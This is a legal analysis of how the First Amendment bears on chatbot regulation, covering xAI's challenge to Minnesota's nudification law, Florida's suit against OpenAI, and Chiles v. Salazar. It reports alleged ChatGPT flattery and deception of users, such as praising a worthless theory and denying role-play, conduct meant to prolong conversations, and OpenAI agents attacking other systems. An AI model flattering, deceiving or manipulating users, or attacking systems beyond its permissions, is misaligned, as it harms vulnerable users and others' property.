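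In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that building a platform that can generate images is not speech, and that any speech that results belongs to the users. It noted that xAI itself had described the output as images "that users create". The office also argued that xAI could not assert the users' rights. xAI says that it prohibits nudified images, bans people who make them and has sued a user over them, so, on the office's argument, its interests are opposed to those of the people the law restricts.

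That last argument shows a limit in Conway's comparison with the beer vendor, who wanted to sell what the customers wanted to buy. If both parts of Minnesota's argument succeed, no one in the case has a First Amendment claim, and the constitutional question must wait until a user sues. A satirist might sue, but someone who wants to make the images that the legislature had in mind seems less likely to.

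The state also argued that the law regulates what a tool can do, and compared it with laws against software that breaks copy protection. The comparison is imperfect because a court has to look at the picture to tell whether someone has violated Minnesota's law, but it can tell whether software unlocks a film without considering the film's content. In the same brief, the state cited *Garcia* for the conclusion that a chatbot app is a product, although Conway had limited that conclusion to defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it.

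No judge has yet issued a reasoned opinion on these questions. Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and so had not shown irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them until he considers the state's motion to dismiss, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The federal government had filed a statement in the case comparing Minnesota's law with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

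On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, blocked the law while xAI appeals, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is weak evidence that the judges regard an AI tool's output as the company's speech. Appeals courts do not usually suspend a state law when they expect the company challenging it to lose, but these judges may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

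The question can also arise in California, where the state's judiciary brought together roughly a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2026, under the name *In re ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Conway's order does not bind a judge there. OpenAI can also argue, as Character Technologies did not, that the output is the developer's own expression, and support that argument with evidence of how it trains its models.

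## Florida's suit against OpenAI: regulating the design or the words?

The office of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and in September it asked a judge to restrict the company before any trial. The case is much larger than Megan Garcia's, and it depends on the distinction Judge Conway drew between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. According to Calvert's *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), other plaintiffs may use the suit as a model, and legislators may take from it ideas about what to prohibit.

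### The complaint and the motion

The state filed its suit on June 1 in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against several OpenAI companies and against Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally. Four rest on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which lets a court impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, a claim that lets a state act against a harm to the whole community.

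Much of the evidence consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself after long exchanges in which, the state alleges, ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Before a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, a student asked ChatGPT about guns and when the student union was busy. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks on a worthless mathematical theory that ChatGPT praised as a great discovery. No court has tested these accounts.

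On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case is pending. Stan reports in *Stop calling it safe* (2026) that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and wants OpenAI to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Two other requests, on collecting data from children under 13 and on false claims about ChatGPT's safety, follow the complaint, which did not specifically ask the court to halt new models or exclude all minors.

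In support, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, attacked other people's systems. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state also argues that it is asking only for what OpenAI has publicly endorsed, since Altman had talked about slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," its lawyers wrote. Even if OpenAI did ask for that, it cannot waive its users' right to receive information.

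### OpenAI's answer and the fight over which court

OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT has become safer. In June the company listed its protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age, and noted that in February 2026 it had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the incidents, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. These changes may help OpenAI against an injunction, which concerns future harm, but may hurt it on the claim for past harm, because a company that has since added an age tool will find it hard to argue that it could not have built one earlier. Walker and Lotz reported in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI did not immediately comment on the September motion.

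OpenAI first argued that the case belonged in federal court. It moved the suit to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). One of Florida's claims relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13, but Florida had written in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. Its lawyers called OpenAI's position "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

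Florida won that argument in September. The federal court held that state consumer protection claims do not give it jurisdiction merely because they rest on a breach of federal law, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected the idea that federal law displaces the state claims so completely that they count as federal ones. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case. Florida filed its motion within about three weeks, before any judge had considered how far the First Amendment limits the claims.

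### Why call it a design defect?

Under strict product liability, a seller must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the seller was careful. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because an ordinary consumer would not expect it to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, and because its dangers outweigh its benefits. The state adds that OpenAI could have built a safer alternative without the harmful features.

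If a court accepts this description, OpenAI loses much of its First Amendment defense. A carmaker cannot object on free speech grounds to a verdict about its brakes, and Florida would say that it is likewise suing over how OpenAI built its chatbot, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

Courts have long limited this kind of claim where the product consists of words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law does not apply to the ideas in a book. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They said software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also count as a product. ChatGPT can resemble an encyclopedia when a user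 asks about the history of mushroom hunting, but it is closer to a chart when a user follows its instructions step by step.

One way to sort Florida's complaints is to ask whether an inspector could find the fault without reading any conversation. The Supreme Court used a similar test in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protests outside abortion clinics, when it asked whether officials had to "examine the content of the message" to know that someone had broken the law.

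### From age checks to role-play

*Age checks* pass this test easily. An inspector can open an account and see whether ChatGPT asks for proof of age. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that the paid version asks users their age without verifying it. A family could claim that the lack of a check let a 12-year-old in, without relying on any particular sentence ChatGPT wrote. But an age check affects speech once the state requires it, because adults must identify themselves before they can read or ask anything.

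*Session limits* can also be separated from content if they work like a timer, ending conversations about algebra and suicide after the same amount of time. Florida's objection is harder to separate from content. The state alleges that ChatGPT suggests further topics in its replies, which brings OpenAI more training data and subscriptions. An inspector can identify such replies only by reading them. A closing question such as "Would you like another example?" can help a student but harm someone who has been awake for two days, so a rule would have to distinguish between the two cases.

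The alleged fault in ChatGPT's memory lies partly in storing what users say and partly in using it in replies. In 2024 OpenAI added a feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. A court could order OpenAI to leave the feature off until a user asks for it, and would not have to consider what ChatGPT writes. But Florida alleges harm from the replies themselves, in which remembered details make ChatGPT seem like someone who knows the user and so draw the user in. New York's act takes a middle course by limiting how long a chatbot may keep using what a minor has told it.

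Florida also objects to chatbots' use of the first person, arguing that "I" and emotional language mislead users into thinking that the chatbot has human characteristics. A rule against "I" would be easy to apply and would not depend on the subject of the conversation, but it would dictate the wording of every reply, including short stories and draft speeches that a user asked for. The deception theory is weak for adults who know they are talking to a machine, though stronger for a young child.

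Design and content are harder to separate with flattery. Florida calls sycophancy a design feature, with some reason. The tendency comes from training, exists before a user types anything, and shows up across thousands of conversations. A former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's chat logs found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI admitted that a GPT-4o update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company could change the model's training, so a different design was possible.

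A jury cannot decide whether ChatGPT's design is defective without judging what ChatGPT wrote. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio alone does not show a defect, because yes is often the right answer. To find a defect, a jury would have to decide that certain answers should have been no. That is easy in Brooks's case, because his mathematical theory was nonsense. But when a user asks whether to leave a marriage or a church, a jury that found the encouraging answer defective would be choosing between opinions, and the "alternative design" would be a chatbot that gave a different one.

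*Intimacy* and *role-play* consist entirely of what the chatbot writes. Florida alleges that ChatGPT poses as a friend or even a romantic partner. Novels and films are also designed to create attachment. Eugene Volokh made this point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), saying that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". He cited *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide, and argued that no jury should decide whether that is reasonable.

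Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, replied that a minor has no constitutional right to be groomed by a machine. That argument works even if a rule targets words rather than design, because states can already keep some sexual material from minors. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, said more generally that output can be speech and still lack protection, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. For the worst conversations in Florida's complaint, including Raine's, her argument seems stronger than the claim that they were not speech.

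Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was only role-playing, and it said no. A court could treat that answer as a false statement of fact about the product without holding that role-play itself is a defect.

The state could also try to regulate what OpenAI trains its models to do, for example by forbidding it to reward replies that lengthen conversations. An inspector could check this from training records without reading any chats. I think this is Florida's best way to regulate engagement and flattery as design, but it could still fail a First Amendment challenge. Newspapers also choose headlines to keep readers, and a court would ask whether the state objected to the training method or to the kind of reply it produced. A decision on an Arkansas law suggests that courts will be skeptical.

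### Two social media laws: Arkansas and Virginia

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 prohibited social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they knew or should have known would cause certain harms to users, including addiction to the platform. Like Florida's defect claim, the law defined a bad design by its effect on users. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued, and in December 2025 a federal court in Fayetteville blocked the law while the case continued.

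According to NetChoice's *Court Sides With Free Speech and Parents by Stopping Arkansas’ Latest Censorship*, the court found that Arkansas's limits on "addictive" algorithms and content were likely unconstitutional content-based restrictions. It also found the phrase "should have known" too vague, because a platform would have to guess at the sensitivities of an unspecified user and remove lawful posts to be safe. NetChoice won the ruling, so its summary may make the decision sound broader than it was. Still, both objections apply to Florida's suit. A chatbot maker cannot tell in advance which user will become dependent on a friendly reply, and making every reply suitable for the most fragile reader would change the product for everyone.

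Arkansas wrote a law specifically for social media, while Florida relies mostly on liability rules that apply to sellers of all kinds of goods. Judges are less suspicious of general rules, as long as the state is not using them to punish a message. Claims about a chatbot's flattery raise that concern more than claims about age checks do.

Virginia's SB 854, which passed the legislature unanimously, looked much more neutral. It required platforms to determine which users were under 16 and limit them to one hour a day on each service unless a parent changed the limit. The state could seek $7,500 for each violation. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked enforcement against NetChoice's members (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026).

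The problem was the definition of a social media platform, which left out services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping, or of material the provider selects. Virginia argued that watching many episodes of a children's cartoon does less harm than scrolling through Instagram. The court took that as an admission that the legislature preferred some speech to other speech, and it applied strict scrutiny. It noted that a child could watch a long religious program on a streaming service but would have to stop watching an online church service on YouTube after an hour.

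The court accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest in protecting children. But it found the law too broad because even adults would have to verify their age, and it thought less restrictive measures were available, such as teaching parents to use existing controls. The court reasoned that a state may enforce a limit a parent has set, but may not set the limit itself and leave the parent to lift it. It added that the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too.

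The last finding weakens the case for chatbot time limits, which had looked fairly safe as content-neutral rules. A legislature can avoid the problem by limiting every chatbot alike, but few would want to cut off a tutoring program after an hour. If it exempts tutoring, it distinguishes by subject, as Virginia did. States could argue, as Virginia could not, that a companion chatbot may affect a child differently from a feed of other people's posts, but they would need evidence. The ruling is also preliminary and does not bind courts elsewhere.

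Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT goes further than Virginia's one-hour limit. It would prevent teenagers from getting help with chemistry homework as well as from having conversations about suicide, and a judge who found Virginia's law too broad would probably not approve it.

### Why an injunction raises the problem of prior restraint

A *prior restraint* is an order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts require a stronger justification for such orders than for penalties imposed afterward. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had stopped a Minneapolis newspaper from publishing after it accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. A judge who restrains future speech has to predict what will do harm, usually without seeing the speech. Injunctions are also harder to resist than statutes, because someone who breaks an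 unconstitutional statute can challenge it as a defense, while courts can usually punish someone who disobeys an injunction even if it later turns out to be invalid.

If chatbot output is speech, an order against prolonging conversations would be a strong form of prior restraint, because it would govern ChatGPT's replies to people who have not yet asked anything. The model picks its words partly at random, so OpenAI could not guarantee that every reply would comply. The company would probably filter heavily and cut off many harmless conversations.

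The Supreme Court allows some orders of this kind. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), it upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. The paper had done this repeatedly, and the order was clear and narrow and did not take effect until the courts had decided that the speech was unprotected. Florida asks for a *temporary* injunction, which would take effect before the courts decided that question. Two of its requests are easier to defend. A ban on false claims about ChatGPT's safety concerns OpenAI's own marketing, and a ban on collecting young children's data without consent restrains little or no speech.

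The request on new models is harder to classify. Building a model is not talking to anyone, and breaking into Hugging Face was not speech, so a court could, with little First Amendment difficulty, order outside tests of whether a model can attack computers. If the outside reviewers also had to approve how a model converses, the order would resemble a licensing system for the press. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban before a judge, and Florida's reviewers would need at least those safeguards.

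By contrast, California judge Harold Kahn issued a much narrower order in April 2026. A woman claimed that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account, which it had already suspended, locked until a hearing about three weeks later, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order stopped him from using that account to ask about anything, but it affected one person, for a short time, and was based on evidence about his own conduct.

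### Damages compared with a ban

To win damages for past harm, Brooks would have to show that ChatGPT's praise injured him, that OpenAI's fault or a defect caused the injury, and how much he lost. OpenAI could reply that he would have pursued the theory anyway. A state could enforce a ban on flattery without such proof, even when the praise encouraged a user to finish a novel. The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Chiles* when it distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban.

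Damages can also silence speakers, which is why Volokh worries about juries. A large verdict over harm to a few users could lead a company to change what its chatbot says to millions. Requiring plaintiffs to prove injury and causation reduces this danger but does not remove it.

Florida's suit has features of both. In its design claim, the state says the defects injured "Florida's general public", so it must prove causation across a population. It relies partly on a four-week MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier. The participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk longer. For the deceptive practices claim, the state need only show that a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation, so a court that counted each use of "I" by ChatGPT as a deception would in effect ban the word,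 whether or not it had hurt anyone.

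## Chiles v. Salazar: when counseling is protected speech

Florida's lawyers treat ChatGPT's conversations as the output of a defective product. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado's lawyers called what a counselor said to her young clients medical treatment. The Supreme Court held in March 2026 that this label did not take her words outside the First Amendment. The case does not concern chatbots, but many of the new state laws restrict conversations meant to comfort or counsel people, and the case shows how far a state may control such conversations when the speaker is a licensed human.

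### The counselor and the Colorado law

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado with a master's degree in clinical mental health. People come to her about trauma, addiction, eating disorders and sexuality. According to her complaint, she begins with no goal in mind and asks clients what they want. Some gay or transgender clients, including minors, are content with who they are and want help with family or friends. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. Chiles says she helps both groups only by talking, without drugs or physical techniques.

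Conversion therapy is treatment meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado barred licensed counselors from practicing it on minors in 2019, and 25 other states have similar bans. Colorado's definition covers "any practice or treatment" aimed at such a change, including efforts to change behavior or reduce same-sex attraction. The statute explicitly allows counselors to offer acceptance and support while a client explores his or her identity, and to assist a client undergoing gender transition. Anyone in Colorado can complain about a counselor to a state board, which can impose a fine, probation or the loss of a license.

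What Chiles could say therefore depended on the client's goal. She could help a 16-year-old boy accept that he was gay, but she could not help him try to stop being attracted to boys. She sued in federal court and lost, then lost again in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado. The Ninth Circuit had treated similar bans as rules about professional conduct, while the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had treated them as restrictions on speech.

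### Why treatment can still be speech

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight justices, started from the premise that a talk therapist only speaks, and that the spoken word is perhaps the most basic form of protected speech. Colorado argued that its law regulated "conduct", "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". Gorsuch rejected that argument, writing that the First Amendment "is no word game".

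He relied on two older decisions. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had charged a man with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. People usually commit that offense through conduct, such as starting a brawl, but Cohen had only displayed words, and the Court ruled for him. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups. The government threatened to apply it to lawyers, doctors and others who wanted to train their members, for example in using international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held that this use of the ban regulated speech because of its content and required demanding review.

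A speaker can persuade a court that a law restricts speech and still lose. In *Holder*, the Court applied demanding review but upheld the ban because it accepted the government's evidence that expert help of any kind could strengthen a terrorist group.

Colorado and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, pointed out that Chiles could still tell clients about conversion therapy, criticize the law, write papers or refer a client to someone without a license. Gorsuch thought this did not help the state, because Chiles still could not express certain views to a client who had asked to hear them. Colorado did not dispute that this restriction was viewpoint discrimination under ordinary First Amendment principles.

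### NIFLA and the two exceptions for professionals

*Professional speech* is what doctors, counselors, lawyers and similar professionals say to clients in their work. For years several appeals courts gave it less protection than other speech, reasoning that a state that licenses a profession may also supervise its advice. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, to post notices saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions to women who qualified. The Court held that California had given no persuasive reason to treat professional speech as a separate category.

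*NIFLA* left two exceptions, which apply to professionals and everyone else alike. One lets the government require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and it will matter for laws that make chatbots remind users that they are talking to a machine. The other covers laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Colorado relied on this second exception, arguing that its ban was mostly about conduct because it covered electric shocks as well as words.

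Gorsuch replied that courts should not ask whether a law mostly regulates conduct. He recognized only two situations in which a burden on speech is incidental. In the first, the law restricts speech because that speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. In the second, the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a city that bans outdoor fires may enforce the ban against a protester who burns a flag.

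Chiles's counseling fit neither description. Her clients wanted to change their own behavior or feelings, which is lawful, and at oral argument Colorado conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could give them the same advice. Colorado also objected to the counseling because of what she would say. Gorsuch added that if therapy counted as conduct merely because it is an activity, teaching and protesting would too.

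### Licensing, informed consent and malpractice

A state can also defend a speech restriction by showing that it belongs to a long tradition. Colorado argued that states have always been able to forbid substandard care, even care that consists of words, and cited laws on medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice. Gorsuch objected that the state was combining three specific traditions into one broad power. The Court had rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when the federal government cited laws against fraud and defamation to defend a much wider power to punish false statements.

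He also thought each tradition failed on its own terms. States began to license counselors only recently, and the briefs in the case dated the first state bill to 1976. More important for chatbots, licensing has traditionally concerned the qualifications a person needs to enter a profession. A state's power to require that counselors have a master's degree does not let it dictate their opinions.

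Informed-consent laws require a doctor to explain a procedure and its risks. They regulate speech that accompanies a physical act, which would be an assault without the patient's consent, and they usually require only facts. Colorado's law, as applied to Chiles, involved no physical act, and it silenced a view instead of requiring a disclosure.

A malpractice plaintiff must prove that a professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Gorsuch wrote that such requirements can leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech, whereas Colorado could punish a counselor whose advice had hurt no one. Malpractice law also sometimes lets a patient agree to unusual care, which Colorado's law did not. Volokh sets out the conditions for such consent in an annotated version of the opinion, *No First Amendment Exception for Professional-Client Speech* (The Volokh Conspiracy).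 For example, under the draft legal treatise that the Court cited, a reasonably informed patient may seek out a different approach if it does not violate public policy.

The most persuasive part of the opinion is a historical example. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. If a state had then forbidden counselors to affirm gay clients, calling it substandard care, a court following Colorado's theory would have applied a lenient test and probably upheld the law. A legislature that wrote today's view of good emotional support into a chatbot statute would run a similar risk, since psychologists may later decide that view was wrong.

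The survival of malpractice suits does not reassure constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who argues in *Conversion therapy and professional speech* (2026) that a state should be able to prevent harm instead of waiting for an injury and a lawsuit. His claim that civil liability for speech has violated the First Amendment since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) goes too far, because *Sullivan* still lets officials recover damages for deliberate or reckless falsehoods. But he is right that the Court did not explain in *Chiles* how much protection a counselor would have in a malpractice suit over words alone.

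A post on *Notice & Comment* (2026), the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how such a suit might work. The client would have to prove that the therapist should have seen that conversion therapy was wrong for this client and that it did harm, but not that it harms people in general. The therapist could invoke a rule that courts judge practitioners by the standards of their own school of thought, such as Jungian standards for a Jungian. But that defense works only if the law recognizes the school as legitimate. Therapists of every school should also notice that a boy is acting under pressure from his parents, or that the sessions are making him suicidal.

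Causation would be hard to prove, because experts would have to say whether the client would have become depressed or attempted suicide anyway, and jurors' attitudes toward gender might affect the answer. Licensing boards avoid that problem because they do not award damages. The post argues that *Chiles* still lets boards discipline a therapist for harming a particular patient. It adds that insurers could refuse to cover conversion therapy or charge more for it, which might discourage the practice nearly as much as the ban did.

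### Kagan's open question

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that Colorado had taken sides. She wrote that a law banning therapy that affirms a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity would be just as invalid. But she wrote that a content-based law that did not favor a viewpoint would pose "a different and more difficult question".

Kagan reasoned that courts distrust content-based laws because such a law may be a disguised attempt to suppress an idea. Courts apply strict scrutiny when that is a realistic possibility, but the Supreme Court has often been more lenient when the danger is slight. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), for example, it upheld a federal rule against registering a trademark that contains a person's name without that person's consent. The rule is content-based because an official must read the trademark to apply it, but it favors no opinion.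 Kagan thought that many rules about what doctors and counselors say might be similar, because medical care nearly always involves talk and a state can hardly regulate that care without referring to what is said.

Jackson doubted that such neutral rules exist in medicine. States require therapists to promote a client's "best interests", for instance, and in her view a board that disciplines a therapist for breaking that rule takes a side, because it has to decide what the therapist should have said. Kagan answered that Jackson's own list of threatened regulations included quite a few neutral ones. A Kansas rule on the list, which forbids professionals to guarantee a cure, is plausibly neutral because it applies to any kind of treatment.

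Chemerinsky has the opposite objection to Kagan's approach. He fears that relaxing strict scrutiny for subject-matter restrictions would substantially weaken free speech. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down an ordinance that let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs giving directions to events, even though the ordinance favored a subject rather than an opinion. Only two justices signed Kagan's concurrence, and a state defending a ban on all AI therapy would need at least three more.

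### Jackson's dissent

Jackson read her dissent from the bench, which justices do to signal strong disagreement, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (2026). She accepted that Colorado restricted Chiles's speech, and even that it did so based on viewpoint. But she focused on the state's aim, which she thought was to regulate a medical treatment that happens to consist of words.

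Jackson's main precedent was *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to give certain information to women seeking abortions. The Court distinguished *Casey* in *NIFLA* because California's notice was not tied to any medical procedure. Jackson argued that for a talk therapist the conversation is the procedure, and that it made no sense to let a state regulate a harmful treatment given with a scalpel but not one given in speech.

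Jackson also argued that every standard of care favors some views over others. A state can punish a doctor who encourages a patient to kill himself, or a dietitian who tells an anorexic patient to eat less, and need not allow the opposite view for balance. Quoting a law professor, she wrote that in medicine "we insist upon competence, not debate." Patients usually cannot judge competing treatments for themselves, and a private consultation adds little to public debate. Chiles could still defend conversion therapy in articles and speeches.

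To guard against censorship, Jackson proposed that courts should be suspicious of a ban that departs substantially from current medical opinion. This test would help courts detect a medical reason that a legislature had invented to silence critics. It would not have helped gay patients in 1952, when the medical profession classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Jackson answered that legislatures can change their laws when the science changes, and that uncertainty about the future has never stopped states from acting on current medical opinion.

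She discussed the evidence at length, unlike the majority. The American Psychological Association had found no evidence that therapy in childhood can change an adult's same-sex orientation, and people who had undergone conversion therapy reported depression, guilt and suicidal thoughts. Chemerinsky criticizes the other justices for not discussing this evidence and asks whether a state could even forbid therapists to advise suicide. He supposes that such a law might pass strict scrutiny, but the Court gave little guidance on how a state would prove its case. The majority did not discuss the evidence because it decided only which test applied and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply it.

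### The clients' age

Gorsuch mentioned that Colorado's ban protected only minors but gave that fact no weight. The *Notice & Comment* post calls the limitation critical. American law often lets states protect children from choices that adults may make. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court relied partly on children's immaturity when it upheld Tennessee's ban on certain gender-affirming medical treatments for minors. The post also distinguishes *Brown*, the video game case, because states have long supervised psychotherapy. The post concedes that the clients' age cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint. Their age might still help Colorado prove a compelling interest.

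Jennifer Bard (2026), a law professor writing for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, argues that the Court did not consider the child as someone with rights of his or her own in either *Skrmetti* or *Chiles*. She also finds it inconsistent that Tennessee could act on disputed medical evidence when Colorado could not, and concludes that the justices followed the outcome they preferred. Another explanation for part of the difference, which Chemerinsky acknowledges, is that *Skrmetti* was not a free speech case.

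The omission matters for chatbots because several of the new laws, including New York's ban on flattery, protect only minors. The Court did not hold that age is irrelevant, and it has never decided how far a state may go in using a viewpoint-neutral rule to protect children from harmful one-to-one counseling.

### What lower courts have done since

No court has yet decided whether Colorado's law passes strict scrutiny. On May 27, 2026, the Tenth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without ruling on that question. Judge Harris Hartz dissented, writing that the law "does not come close" to passing and that any scientific evidence supporting the law would probably have emerged by then. He also noted that Colorado does not restrict conversion therapy by unlicensed people, including clergy, although much of the criticism of the practice concerns them. He asked why the state would leave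 them free to practice it if the need to stop it were compelling.

The parties then agreed to a temporary order, which Judge Gordon Gallagher signed on June 2. It stops Colorado from enforcing the law against Chiles's talk-only counseling while the case continues, according to The Gazette's *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor* (2026). Colorado had changed its definition of conversion therapy, effective July 1, and the two sides planned to negotiate what the change meant for her.

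The first significant extension of *Chiles* to licensing came on June 24, in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026). Elizabeth Brokamp, a Virginia counselor who sees clients by video and telephone, wanted to treat people in Washington, D.C., which requires its own license. To get one based on her Virginia license, she needed several years of independent practice and proof of 3,500 hours of counseling, among other things. Practicing without one could mean a year in jail. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the licensing requirement regulated her speech because her work consisted of talking to clients, and that it failed even intermediate scrutiny as applied to her. The court did not strike down the requirement for everyone, and the District has appealed.

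Two months later, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result for doctors. New Jersey requires a license of any physician who advises patients there by video. A cancer specialist in Boston and a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh sued, saying that they wanted only to talk to their patients in New Jersey. The court ruled for the state in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), even though Judge Hardiman agreed that the law restricted speech and was content-based, since giving a diagnosis triggers it. He also followed *Chiles* in rejecting the state's claim that the burden on speech was incidental.

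Hardiman relied on the history of medical licensing. Henry VIII gave London's Royal College of Physicians the power to license doctors in 1518, when physicians left surgery to others and did little but talk and prescribe. By the 1830s nearly every American state had a licensing law, though enforcement was weak and most states soon repealed theirs. By 1898 every state had one. Hardiman concluded that strict scrutiny was the wrong test for such an old practice, especially since licensing does not control what a licensed doctor recommends. The law survived intermediate scrutiny because the specialists complained only of fees of several hundred dollars, paperwork and a wait of up to a few months.

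The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because doctors have a much longer history of licensing than counselors, and Brokamp faced heavier requirements than those the specialists challenged. But the courts disagree about whether licensing rules are content-based. In 2023, before *Chiles*, the Second Circuit rejected Brokamp's challenge to New York's license for counselors. It reasoned that the license requirement depended on the purpose and setting of a conversation, and that a counselor and client could discuss anything from anxiety to favorite movies. Hardiman thought New Jersey's law was different because it depended on the message itself.

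Brokamp's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, want a broader ruling. They argue that the First Amendment prohibits licensing requirements for every occupation that consists of speech, including law, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). If the D.C. Circuit accepted that argument, a state could hardly use its licensing laws against an AI therapist. The court could instead affirm on the narrower ground that the District asked too much of a counselor whom Virginia had already licensed.

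Other cases concern what professionals say outside treatment. In September the Eighth Circuit revived a doctor's suit to limit a Minnesota medical board's investigations into his public statements about COVID-19, finding that the trial judge had "set the bar too high" for an early stage of the case (Law360's *8th Circ. Revives Doctor's Suit Over COVID Speech Probes*). Jackson's theory would not have helped the board much, because it covers only what professionals say to their patients during care.

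California has had more success with a different label, government speech. It requires continuing medical education courses to discuss how implicit bias affects treatment. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement, reasoning that the content of such heavily regulated courses is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Thomas, dissenting in *Khatibi v. Yip* (2026), objected that a state cannot remove First Amendment protection simply by regulating speech heavily. Justice Samuel Alito joined him, and Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case. A state might argue that chatbot output is government speech too, but users are unlikely to think that the government is speaking when a companion app answers them.

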